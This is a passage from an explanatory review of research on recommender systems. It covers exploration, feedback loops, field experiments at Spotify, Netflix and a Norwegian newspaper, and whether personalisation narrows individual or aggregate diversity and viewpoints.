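Exploration is also a less reliable remedy when tastes shift. Adding a little randomness to the system with perfect knowledge sped up the drift, because it helped the system find items with fast-growing appeal. More randomness slowed the drift. Jiang and colleagues got the best results by combining continuous exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that no item had to appear repeatedly.

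The model treats items as independent, so watching ten football clips cannot reduce a user's interest in an eleventh. Pinterest's experience suggests that repetition does put people off, at least on its home feed. Whether exposure mainly builds interest or causes boredom probably depends on the content. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a platform cannot observe interest directly.

### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

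A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms offers evidence that a deployed system may have been stuck in such a loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For just over a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

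The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. Those in the treatment group used the app more, especially at night.

| Period | Total use | Use between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +2.18% | +14.75% |
| Weeks 1 to 6 afterwards | +0.8% to +1.0% | +4.4% to +6.9% |
| Week 7 | No significant change | +4.2% |
| Week 8 | No significant change | +3.6% |

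Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it had little evidence that they wanted more. The campaign forced it to explore, and it learned from the responses.

Their model explains why the system had not corrected itself earlier. After each round of data, its belief about how much of a category the user wants becomes

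new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × true taste

where w is larger when the data are more informative. The system changes its recommendations only if the belief moves far enough to justify the cost of an update. Smaller movements fall in what Luo and colleagues call the inaction zone.

For example, suppose that a user's ideal feed is 30% celebrity videos, the system's estimate is 10%, and the system updates the feed only when its estimate changes by more than five percentage points. If w is 0.1 for routine data, the estimate rises to 12% and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises w to 0.5, the estimate rises to 20% and the system updates the feed.

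The model covers only one round of routine data. If a real system accumulated small pieces of evidence over many rounds, its belief would eventually leave the inaction zone without a campaign. The explanation therefore works best if routine data contain almost no information about the neglected category.

Luo and colleagues considered several other explanations. Engagement rose across many categories, whereas a response to the novelty of the reminders should have centred on the reminders themselves. Engagement also stayed higher for weeks. If the celebrities had persuaded viewers that late-night entertainment was worth staying up for, the effect should have faded with the message. The lasting rise counts against a purely short-lived reaction, but the effect on night use fell by about half in the first week after the campaign, so novelty could account for part of the initial jump.

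The reminders might also have acted as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, the researchers analysed what the system recommended separately from how often people watched it. The feed shifted towards categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds before the campaign. People also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown, but this increase was no larger in celebrity-related categories than in others. That fits a change in the recommender better than a new interest in celebrities. A stronger attachment to the whole platform also seems unlikely, because live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change.

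Other results fit the explanation less well. The share of games in the feed rose by 3.9% of its previous level during the campaign and stayed there. Celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5%, then 0.6%, although it was the content the system had supposedly undersupplied. Luo and colleagues also predicted the largest shifts among people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

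The size of the effect is also puzzling. Only 18.5% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came through the reminders, one clip of less than 30 seconds raised night use among the people who saw it by 93% of the average for untreated users. These people were probably already heavier night users, so the increase relative to their own habits would be smaller, but still very large.

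Habit could have contributed to the lasting effects. Someone who stays up late once may do so again, and the recommender would then learn from their night-time viewing. Luo and colleagues argue that habit alone would repeat old viewing patterns, but habit combined with a recommender that adapts to it could change the feed. The experiment gives strong evidence that a small intervention had lasting effects, but weaker evidence that hidden demand for celebrity videos caused them.

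The study by Luo and colleagues also doesn't show that escaping a loop makes a feed more varied, because it reports no overall measure of diversity. As games took up more of the feed, the shares of books and current affairs fell by 2.4% and 1.8% of their previous levels.

### Recommenders that generate their choices

Newer recommenders may respond differently to learning from their own recommendations. A generative recommender gives each item a short code that runs from broad to specific, and recommends an item by producing its code one part at a time, much as a language model produces text. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two that score each item directly, SASRec and Mamba4Rec.

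One simulation created about 4,900 users from Amazon data on office products and about 19,400 from data on toys. A language model played each user, using a profile based on a real customer's history. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender showed every user five items, the language model picked one for each user, and the recommender retrained on the choices.

The variety of categories on the five-item slates fell in almost every comparison, but generally more slowly with the generative systems. It rose in one case, with OneRec and the finest toy categories, where the slates' entropy stayed about 50% above its initial level. The table also gives the average overlap between different users' slates in the final round and the Gini index, which measures how unevenly the system showed the toys.

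| System | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini index for toys, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

The generative systems kept different users' recommendations more distinct on office products, but OneRec ended with the most overlap between users on toys. All four systems became more concentrated on popular items. The generative systems' concentration rose less on toys, partly because it was already high in the first round.

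TIGER's office-product recommendations came from fewer broad regions of the catalogue over time, though the items within those regions still varied. The ten most common values for the first and broadest part of the item code accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Variety in the final, most specific part fell much less.

Larger models continued to cover more of the catalogue. For toys, the largest version of OneRec still used 129 of the 256 possible values for the first part of the code in the last round, compared with 63 for the smallest.

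Yang and colleagues did not check the simulated users against real behaviour, and they ran each setup only once. The simulated users also had to pick an item in every round, so they could not leave when the slates became repetitive. The experiment can compare how quickly these systems narrow under the same rules, but it can't show how much real feeds would narrow or whether losing variety would reduce engagement.

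### Why short tests undervalue exploration

Exploration usually lowers engagement at first and raises it later. In the football example, it adds only one click over the first 1,000 clips but about 18 over the next 1,000. If the system's early estimates for a user were right, exploration only lowers engagement. A short test may therefore find no benefit on average, even if the policy would raise engagement over a longer period.

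Tests on recorded data are especially unfavourable to unfamiliar suggestions, because they reward a system for predicting what people did under the old recommender. *NEXT* (2026) describes a system that uses a model of images and text to find videos that follow logically from what someone has watched. The paper rejects the usual offline measures because they penalise sensible suggestions that are new to the user. In live tests on a platform with about 100 million users, the system raised viewing time by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%. The increases are so similar that people may have seen a wider range of videos only because they watched for longer.

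Live tests have another weakness, which Su and colleagues studied on a short-video platform with billions of users. If exploration turns up a good new video, the system can also recommend it to the control group. Both groups then benefit, but only the treatment group receives the exploratory recommendations that fail.

To prevent this, they divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users saw only its own part of the catalogue. In one group, the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it had to compete without this help. Within a week, 119% more videos then gained over 100 further positive responses than in the control group. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million responses.

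The researchers tested whether a larger pool of successful videos matters to users by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some people for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model of survey answers, fell, and the loss grew over time. This supports the case for exploration only indirectly, because removing videos that people already enjoy may have a larger effect than adding new ones.

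Exploratory content may also benefit people in ways that don't depend on the catalogue. *PIE* (2023) separated the effect of seeing this content from the effect of learning from people's responses to it. Showing the content without learning from the responses raised a measure of connections between users and creators by 0.55%. Using the responses to make recommendations to people who saw no exploratory content made no measurable difference. When people saw the content and the system also learned from the responses, the measure rose 3.5%, so most of the gain came from combining the two.

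Another test by Su and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that exploration broadens what individuals engage with. They replaced the model's estimate of whether a user would finish a video with a random draw from the plausible range, as in Thompson sampling. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The change rewarded uncertainty and contained no measure of how different the videos were, so the extra breadth was a by-product. Some of the increase may reflect greater use of the app, since people who watch more videos tend to come across more topics.

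## What field experiments find about what people consume

A company can measure the effect of a recommender by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing what they then buy, watch or read. The published results seem to conflict. In one experiment, recommendations narrowed the range of what each person consumed and made people's choices less alike. In another, each shopper's range stayed the same or grew, but shoppers converged on the same products. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared and measured, and in how advanced the algorithm was.

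### Blockbusters and the long tail

The earliest arguments were about aggregate diversity. Physical shops have limited shelf space and stock what sells best, but online shops can list almost everything. In 2006 the journalist Chris Anderson popularised the idea that demand would therefore move from hits to a "long tail" of niche products, which recommenders would help people find. Several early studies did find that consumption shifted away from popular titles as it moved online, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026).

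In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar argued that recommenders could reduce diversity, because popularity bias leads them to favour products that already sell well. They also showed that each person's range can widen while overall consumption narrows, because the system may suggest the same products to everyone, even if they are new to each shopper. This would explain why shoppers who say that recommendations help them discover things are often surprised to hear that diversity can fall.

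Economists added a third prediction, that easier searching might help both the biggest hits and the most specialised products while hurting everything in between.

### "Customers who bought this item also bought"

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) tested these ideas on the website of a large North American retailer. Their experiment covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. It compared sales with and without collaborative filtering, the method behind Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought" lists.

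The recommendation lists made sales more concentrated across a wide range of product categories, and lists built from purchases had a larger effect than lists built from page views. Individual shoppers' purchases did not always narrow. Carnegie Mellon University reports in a summary of the research that people explored and bought more products, but shoppers as a group kept ending up at the same ones. According to Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*, an analysis of which products people bought together found that similar users explored the same kinds of products.

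Niche products sold more than before but lost market share, because sales of popular products grew faster. Suppose niche products sell 100 units a week and popular ones 900. If recommendations raise those figures to 110 and 1,090, niche sellers are better off, but their share of sales falls from 10% to about 9%. Whether recommendations helped the long tail therefore depends on whether it is measured by units sold or by market share.

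This kind of system recommends products that the same people buy or view. It has no instruction to vary its recommendations, but it also isn't designed to maximise clicks or time spent. The experiment is therefore good evidence about recommendations learned from behaviour, but less direct evidence about training for engagement.

### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues studied a two-week test that Spotify ran in April and May 2019 as part of a product launch. Four of the six authors worked at Spotify, and Holtz was an intern there. The 852,937 participants were paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with each person's demographic group. For the treatment group, a neural network used each person's music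 listening and demographic details to choose the podcasts they were most likely to follow.

Both shelves were meant only to get people to listen to podcasts, and the paper mentions no diversity rule for either. The experiment is therefore one of the cleanest available tests of what happens when a company personalises recommendations purely for engagement.

| Measure | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts | Change |
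|---|---|---|---|
| Users who played any podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36.33% |
| Podcast streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.90% |
| Category entropy per listener | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.51% |
| Category entropy per user, including non-listeners | 0.047 | 0.057 | +21.16% |
| Difference between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 | +5.96% |
| Gini index across the top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7.2% |

Holtz and colleagues use the difference between listeners as their main measure of aggregate diversity. They compare each listener's mix of categories with the average mix and calculate

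difference = average of (1 − cosine similarity)²

The result is 0 if every listener has the same mix, and it rises as people's mixes move further from the average. It measures how much listeners differ from each other, so it would be 0 even if everyone split their time evenly between thirteen categories. The Gini index, which measures how unequally streams are spread over individual podcasts, also showed greater diversity. Personalisation therefore spread listening over more podcasts and made listeners' mixes less alike.

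### Why the individual result is less certain

The 11.51% fall in individual diversity comes from comparing only the people who listened in each group. Random assignment made the full groups alike but not their listeners, because the shelf affected who became a listener.

Out of every 1,000 users, about 48 played a podcast when Spotify showed popular ones, and about 65 did when it showed personalised ones. The extra 17 may have been people with only a mild interest in podcasts. If their average entropy was about 0.35, they could explain the whole fall in listeners' average entropy, without anyone else listening to a narrower range. Averaging over all users avoids this problem, but non-listeners have an entropy of zero, so the average can rise when more people start listening, even if each listener's range is narrower.

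Holtz and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf. They used age, gender and account age to calculate how likely each person was to belong to this group, and weighted the data accordingly. In this group, entropy fell by 11.29% and people played an average of 0.082 fewer podcasts. The growth in listening came entirely from people who would not have tried a podcast if shown the popular list.

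This estimate can be read as causal only if those three characteristics capture every relevant difference between the two kinds of listener, and they probably don't. Together with the choice of shelf, they explain only about 0.4% of the variation in who listened, so the method barely distinguishes the two kinds of listener. The estimate is therefore unsurprisingly close to the raw difference and adds little independent support.

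The category labels are another difficulty, because one podcast can have several. Someone who played a single podcast labelled as both comedy and news would count as having varied listening. Listeners in the control group averaged about 1.6 streams each, so if every podcast had only one label, their average entropy could not have been higher than about 0.42. It was 0.62, so about a third or more of the measured variety came from podcasts with several labels. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in measured variety came from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

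The shelf also disappeared as soon as a person played or followed any podcast, and Spotify didn't update the recommendations during the test. The experiment therefore measured how personalisation affected people as they started listening to podcasts. It could not measure the effect of daily personalised suggestions from a system that learns from people's responses.

Some of the effect reached other parts of the app. Among people who played podcasts from the home screen, the entropy of those streams was 17.70% lower in the treatment group. For podcasts that people found elsewhere, such as through search, it was 3.31% lower. Both comparisons have the same selection problem as the overall figure.

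After the test, the differences between the two groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that people go back to their usual habits once the recommendations stop. Spotify removed the shelf for a while and then gave everyone the personalised version in late May, so from then on both groups had the same kind of shelf. Still, two weeks of different recommendations left no lasting difference in what people listened to, which counts against a quick and permanent change in taste.

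### Other evidence that individual range narrows

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) ran an experiment at a news website comparing an algorithm's choices with those of human editors. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary, personalisation also reduced the diversity of what individuals read here, and the reduction spread to parts of the site that were not personalised. Holtz and colleagues don't say whether the site applied a diversity rule. Editors usually aim for a mixed front page, so replacing their choices with an algorithm's may remove variety that editors had deliberately included.

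Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020) analyzed Spotify listening records rather than running an experiment. Music that people chose for themselves was more diverse than what the algorithms chose for them. People whose listening became more diverse over time did so by relying less on algorithms. Those with more diverse listening were less likely to leave the service and more likely to become paying subscribers.

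The records can't establish that diversity causes people to stay, because a love of music may lead people to listen more widely, choose more of their music themselves and keep their subscriptions. If diversity does cause people to stay, the podcast shelf could have raised listening in the short term but reduced subscriptions later, and training a system on subscriptions would have favored more variety.

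### What Netflix's older algorithms would do today

Most of these studies compare personalised recommendations with none, or with choices that ignore the individual. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) instead compares better and worse personalisation. It estimates what Netflix subscribers would watch if the company replaced its current system with a simpler one. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees and the sixth was a paid contractor.

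The estimates come from a model in which a subscriber watches one title or nothing each day. A title's appeal depends on how well it matches what the person has watched before, and it increases if Netflix recommends the title. These two effects are hard to separate because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to want them anyway, so the researchers relied on the small random variations that exploration introduces into recommendations. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million US subscribers, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles.

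The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix promoted some categories of title at the expense of others. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what people did. The researchers then simulated three replacements for the current system. One was matrix factorisation, the basis of Netflix's recommender about ten years earlier, which describes each user and title with a short list of numbers learned from viewing records.

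| Replacement | Engagement | Herfindahl index | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The inverse of the Herfindahl index gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration of viewing. Replacing the current system with one that recommends the most popular titles would reduce that number by 30%, and replacing it with matrix factorisation would reduce it by 27%. Random recommendations would increase it by less than 3%, so the current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would, with much higher engagement.

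The Gini index hardly changes in any of the three cases. It gives a lot of weight to the thousands of titles that few people watch under any system, while the Herfindahl index mainly reflects the biggest hits. A researcher who reported only the Gini index would conclude that the algorithm barely affects aggregate diversity.

These are simulations, and they use a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may perform worse than the system Netflix used in 2015. The study does not report how varied each person's viewing is or whether the current system has a diversity rule. The themed rows on Netflix's home page can create some variety by themselves. If Netflix also applies a diversity rule, part of the current system's advantage over the older algorithm could come from that rule rather than from better predictions.

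### Two months of improvements at Netflix

Aridor and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids some of these problems. From February to April 2025, Netflix kept part of a sample of 8,559,252 subscribers on the recommender as it stood at the start. The rest received every improvement the company released over 60 days. Netflix changed the structure of the ranking models, the weight given to actions such as plays and ratings, and the data the models used, and added specialised models for particular parts of the app. All the authors worked for Netflix during the study.

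Aridor and colleagues say that none of the changes aimed to promote titles of a particular level of popularity. Netflix trains the system on signals of engagement, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which it uses as proxies for whether people will keep subscribing. It had also tested each change separately to confirm that it was an improvement, so the rise in engagement was to be expected. The effect on the spread of viewing is more informative, because Netflix was not trying to change it.

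| Outcome | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Herfindahl index of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Herfindahl index of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The researchers divided titles into the most-played 5%, the next 45% and the bottom half. Recommendations and plays moved from the top group to the middle one, while the bottom half gained almost nothing. This contradicts the prediction that the middle would lose to both extremes. It also doesn't support the original long-tail hope that the most obscure titles would benefit.

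The changes are small, but they come from only two months of work. For both engagement and concentration, they are about a twentieth of the estimated difference between matrix factorisation and the current system.

The number of different titles per person is the only result that bears on how varied each person's viewing was. It rose about twice as fast as the number of plays, so people weren't just watching more of the same titles. But it doesn't reflect what the titles are like. Someone who watches eleven crime dramas instead of ten counts as having a wider range. Each episode of a series counts as a separate play, while the whole series counts as one title, so the number of titles can rise because people start more series and finish fewer.

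With the improved recommender system, people watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter. But the share of titles watched that long fell slightly, and the share rated positively also fell. Aridor and colleagues think the system led people to try extra titles that they liked somewhat less than their usual choices. They could not tell whether the titles that replaced people's earlier choices were better or worse.

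Like the simulation study, the paper does not rule out a diversity rule in the underlying system. But both groups would have started with the same rule, so it could not by itself have caused the difference between them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that improving engagement predictions can increase aggregate diversity without anyone asking for it.

### Why better predictions spread viewing

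Aridor and colleagues explain the result with a model of popularity bias. A title's true appeal to a user is its general popularity plus that user's personal taste for it. The system knows the popularity but has only a noisy signal of the taste, so it gives the signal partial weight:

score = popularity + a / (1 + a) × taste signal

Here *a* rises with the quality of the algorithm and with the amount of viewing data on the title. If *a* is close to zero, the system recommends the biggest hit to everyone, regardless of personal taste. As *a* grows, the score approaches the title's true appeal.

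Suppose that *a* is 1 for a moderately popular film and 0.1 for a niche film with a tenth as much data, and that an improvement to the algorithm then triples both values. For simplicity, suppose also that the taste signals happen to be accurate.

| Film | Popularity | User's taste | True appeal | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big hit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Moderately popular | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
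| Niche | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Before the improvement, the system recommends the hit. Afterwards, it recommends the moderately popular film, which this user would enjoy more. The niche film would be the best choice, but the system still has too little data to recommend it. If the user wouldn't have watched anything when shown the hit, the new recommendation also raises engagement.

In the model, the titles that gain most change as algorithms improve. A very crude system recommends hits to everyone, a good one finds audiences for the middle of the catalogue, and a nearly perfect one would do the same for niche titles. Netflix's results fit the middle stage, but they don't prove the explanation, because the researchers assume that the middle gains most over the relevant range and the experiment tested all the improvements together. Changing the weights on plays and ratings, for example,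 might have favoured different titles even if the system had become no better at predicting people's tastes.

Here the system recommends one title to each person, and viewing spreads out across titles because the system predicts each person's tastes more accurately and those tastes differ. In the theory of slates, by contrast, a system varies its recommendations to hedge against uncertainty about what the user wants. Better predictions could also narrow an individual's range, if all the titles that suit that person are alike.

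### A newspaper's front page

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. The test ran on mobile phones for 34 days from the end of November 2023. Three of the six authors work for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten.

The newspaper ordered the control group's articles by popularity (50%), recency (25%) and how well each had attracted clicks on the front page (25%). For the treatment group, it reduced those weights to 40%, 20% and 20% and gave the remaining 20% to a personal score. The score was calculated from three weeks of subscribers' clicks using matrix factorisation, and it included no measure of variety.

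However, the newspaper's editors strongly influenced what both groups saw. They placed the first four articles and three or four others further down by hand. They also chose the pool from which the algorithm could draw, following rules that guaranteed a minimum number of certain types of article, such as opinion pieces. The test therefore measures the effect of adding a little personalisation to a selection that people have already diversified.

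| Measure | Control | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of displayed articles that readers clicked | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Different articles shown per day, across all readers | 142 | 245 |
| Gini index of displays across sections | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gini index of clicks across sections | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Share of a reader's clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

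The click rate rose mainly because people scrolled past fewer articles, and clicks per reader went up by only about 1%. The number of different articles shown rose much more. Even a small personal component in the ranking brings different articles to the top for different people, whereas a shared ranking gives everyone nearly the same list.

Holzleitner and colleagues also report that the average popularity of the articles shown each day fell by 49%. This largely restates the same result. They calculate average popularity by dividing total appearances by the number of different articles, so it falls automatically when a similar number of appearances is spread over 245 articles instead of 142.

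Clicks were spread more widely across the readership as a whole, but this does not establish the researchers' suggestion that subscribers will be better informed in the long run. The Gini figures pool everyone's clicks, so they could improve even if each reader kept to a single section, as long as different readers chose different ones. The only result for individual readers is the fall in the share of clicks on popular articles, and a reader can lower that share without reading more widely by swapping a popular football story for an obscure one.

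Holzleitner and colleagues also describe an earlier one-month test on a commercial news app, by Zheng and colleagues (2018), in which a reinforcement learning system raised both click rates and the diversity of the articles people read. The system used additional exploration and took account of how active users were. Not every component helped when the researchers tested it separately, so it is hard to say where the variety came from.

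### Why the results differ

On aggregate diversity, Lee and Hosanagar stand alone in finding a decrease.

| Study | Comparison | Individual range | Aggregate diversity | Diversity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Same or wider | Lower | None in the lists |
| Holtz and colleagues | Popular podcasts | Probably narrower | Higher | None mentioned |
| Zielnicki and colleagues (simulation) | Popular titles or an older algorithm | No result | Higher | Unclear |
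| Aridor and colleagues | The system two months earlier | More titles | Higher | Unclear |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | Ranking without personalisation | Fewer popular articles | Higher | Editors' rules in both groups |

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because Lee and Hosanagar looked at sales of products rather than categories. That can't fully explain the disagreement about aggregate diversity, because Holtz and colleagues also found that listening became more evenly spread across individual podcasts.

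Whether a recommender appears to spread or concentrate consumption can depend on what it is compared with. In the Netflix simulations, matrix factorisation lowers the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, by 3.5% compared with a list of the most popular titles. It raises the index by 41% compared with random recommendations, the closest of the simulated options to having no guidance. Spotify and Aftenposten used baselines that relied heavily on popularity, and almost any personalisation will produce more variety than those. Lee and Hosanagar used a baseline with no recommendations.

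The maturity of the algorithm also matters. Lee and Hosanagar tested traditional collaborative filters, which are prone to popularity bias. An early collaborative filter at Google News had the same problem. Holzleitner and colleagues report that it often recommended entertainment stories to people who had never read any, and that Google's engineers responded in 2010 by adding a model of each reader's interests. In the Netflix simulations, matrix factorisation concentrates viewing almost as much as a popularity list does, but the current system does not. Repeating Lee and Hosanagar's experiment with a current algorithm might therefore show a smaller decrease, or none.

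The results for individuals are harder to reconcile, perhaps because the experiments measured variety in different ways. Lee and Hosanagar found that the variety of shoppers' purchases held steady or increased, and Netflix's subscribers tried more titles, but Spotify's listeners spread their time over fewer categories. All these results could be true of the same person, since good personalisation may lead people to try more things of fewer kinds. This is a guess, because none of the experiments reports both the number of different items and the variety of categories for the same users.

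## Whether variety of topic brings variety of viewpoint

A feed can cover many subjects and still present only one side of politics. The reasons given earlier for expecting variety also apply less well to opinions. Someone who is tired of reading about tax may want a recipe, or a column on housing by the same writer, and neither would give them an opposing view on tax. Pinterest's tests suggest that people tire of repetitive images and videos, but not that they tire of reading views they agree with.

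Hedging depends on uncertainty about what the user wants, and a person's politics are probably easier to infer than the film they want tonight. Suppose a system is designed to get at least one click from a user who clicks on 20% of posts from their own side and none from the other. Chen and Karger's rule puts the first right-wing post third if the system estimates a 60% chance that the user is left-wing, and fifteenth if it estimates a 95% chance.

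At Netflix, better predictions spread viewing over more titles because people's tastes differ. With political content, the same process could lead people on each side to different sources. Variety across all users would then be high even if each user saw only one side.

### The filter-bubble dispute

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and developed the idea in a 2011 book. A personalised system uses people's behaviour to infer who they are and what they like, then shows them more of what they like. Pariser argued that people would therefore see fewer conflicting viewpoints and that society would fragment. People knowingly choose a partisan newspaper, but they don't choose a filter bubble and can't easily see what it leaves out.

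A common view is that people narrow their own exposure more than algorithms do. Researchers from Oxford, Stanford and Microsoft studied the browsing of 50,000 American news readers in 2013. Search engines and social media contributed to political segregation, but people did most of their news reading by going directly to mainstream sites that leaned left or right.

Data from Facebook are consistent with both views. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) examined what all active adult users in the United States saw in 2020 and found that most of it came from like-minded sources. That alone doesn't show that the algorithm is responsible, because people choose their friends and the pages they follow. Political information and news made up a small fraction of what people saw, which limits how much political content any ranking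 could filter.

### What a guaranteed minimum would cost

Even if a recommender trained for engagement doesn't show users opposing views, a platform might be able to add them with little loss of engagement. Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, calculated that loss in a simplified model of Twitter.

In the model, posts come in T types, and each user has a fixed probability of retweeting each type. Users see posts retweeted by the accounts they follow. In each round, the platform also adds at most one post per user and chooses its type. Engagement is the expected number of retweets once the flow of posts has settled. Diversity is the smallest amount of any one type that any user sees. This measure is strict because the platform scores zero if even one user never sees one of the types.

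A platform that aims only for engagement does best by showing each user a single type of content, whichever produces the most retweets from that user and from the people their retweets reach. Users see any other type only through the accounts they follow.

Now suppose the platform must show every user at least δ posts of every type per round. This is always possible if δ is no more than 1/T. The share of engagement it loses is then at most the smaller of

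T × δ × (1 − α/β) and (T − 1) × δ

Here every user's average retweet probability across the types is at least α, and no retweet probability is higher than β.

Suppose there are two types, left and right, and everyone retweets 10% of posts from their own side and 2% from the other. Then α is 6% and β is 10%. Guaranteeing everyone a tenth of a post of each type per round reduces retweets by at most 2 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 8%. If people never retweet the other side, the loss is at most 10%, because the platform gives up no more than a tenth of its slots. If they retweet both sides equally often, the guarantee does not reduce retweets.

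The formula is easy to derive if nobody follows anyone. Baumann and colleagues' main result is that it still holds in any network, however retweets spread. Retweets from followed accounts can help by supplying part of the minimum.

To see how many retweets this guarantee might lose in practice, the researchers used data on 7,284 people who tweeted about abortion around 30 June 2016, shortly after the US Supreme Court struck down restrictions in Texas. They grouped hashtags into four types and estimated how often each person retweeted each type. Giving up 5% of retweets guaranteed everyone about 0.03 posts of every type per round, compared with the 9% loss that the worst-case formula allows for the same guarantee. Giving up 10% raised the guarantee to about 0.07. The trade-off usually improved when the researchers scaled up the retweet probabilities, and a 5% loss could then guarantee more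 than 0.06.

These estimates may not show how much engagement a platform would lose by showing users opposing views. Baumann and colleagues formed the types from hashtags that often appeared together, so a type could as easily be a subject as a political side. The model's users also never get bored, so a diversity requirement can't raise engagement, and they never leave because they see posts they dislike.

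### Models in which recommendations split people into camps

Baumann and colleagues treat people's preferences as fixed. In other models, recommendations change opinions, and the new opinions then shape later recommendations.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* presents a simple version. A user's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and each recommendation pulls it towards the stance of the content:

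next opinion = (1 − a) × current opinion + a × stance

The recommender shows content with a stance of 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content with a stance of 0 to everyone else. If *a* is 0.1, two people who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations, and they keep moving apart.

Random recommendations weaken this effect. If a fifth of recommendations have a random stance, the average stance shown to the first person is 0.9, so that person's opinion settles around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. In simulations with 100 users, more randomness reduced both polarisation and engagement.

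In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) simulated 600 users and 50 creators, with friends influencing each other and creators adapting to their audiences. When the recommender favoured the creators closest to each user's opinion, users formed distinct clusters around creators.

The researchers then set the recommender to target the average opinion of the people near each user in the social network. When it averaged over everyone within three steps of the user, clustering fell sharply and satisfaction stayed high. At six steps, clustering was also low, but users were much less satisfied.

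Variety of viewpoint also depends on the kind of engagement signal. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated people who could like, dislike or ignore videos and stop watching early. Initially neutral populations were more likely to become polarised, while already polarised populations did not become more so. Polarisation could fall when the recommender also favoured videos popular with everyone, so a signal pooled across users can work against the narrowing that comes from each person's own history.

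### The assumption behind the clusters

The clusters depend heavily on the assumption that people engage most with content they already agree with. Schüepp and colleagues measure satisfaction by how close the content is to the user's opinion. They prove that showing anything other than the closest match lowers satisfaction, but this follows directly from their definition.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* assumes that engagement is proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the content's stance. That formula doesn't support the recommender's rule for people below 0.5. Someone with an opinion of 0.3 would not engage with content at 0 but would engage somewhat with content at 1. A recommender that maximised engagement would therefore show that person content at 1, the extreme further from their own opinion.

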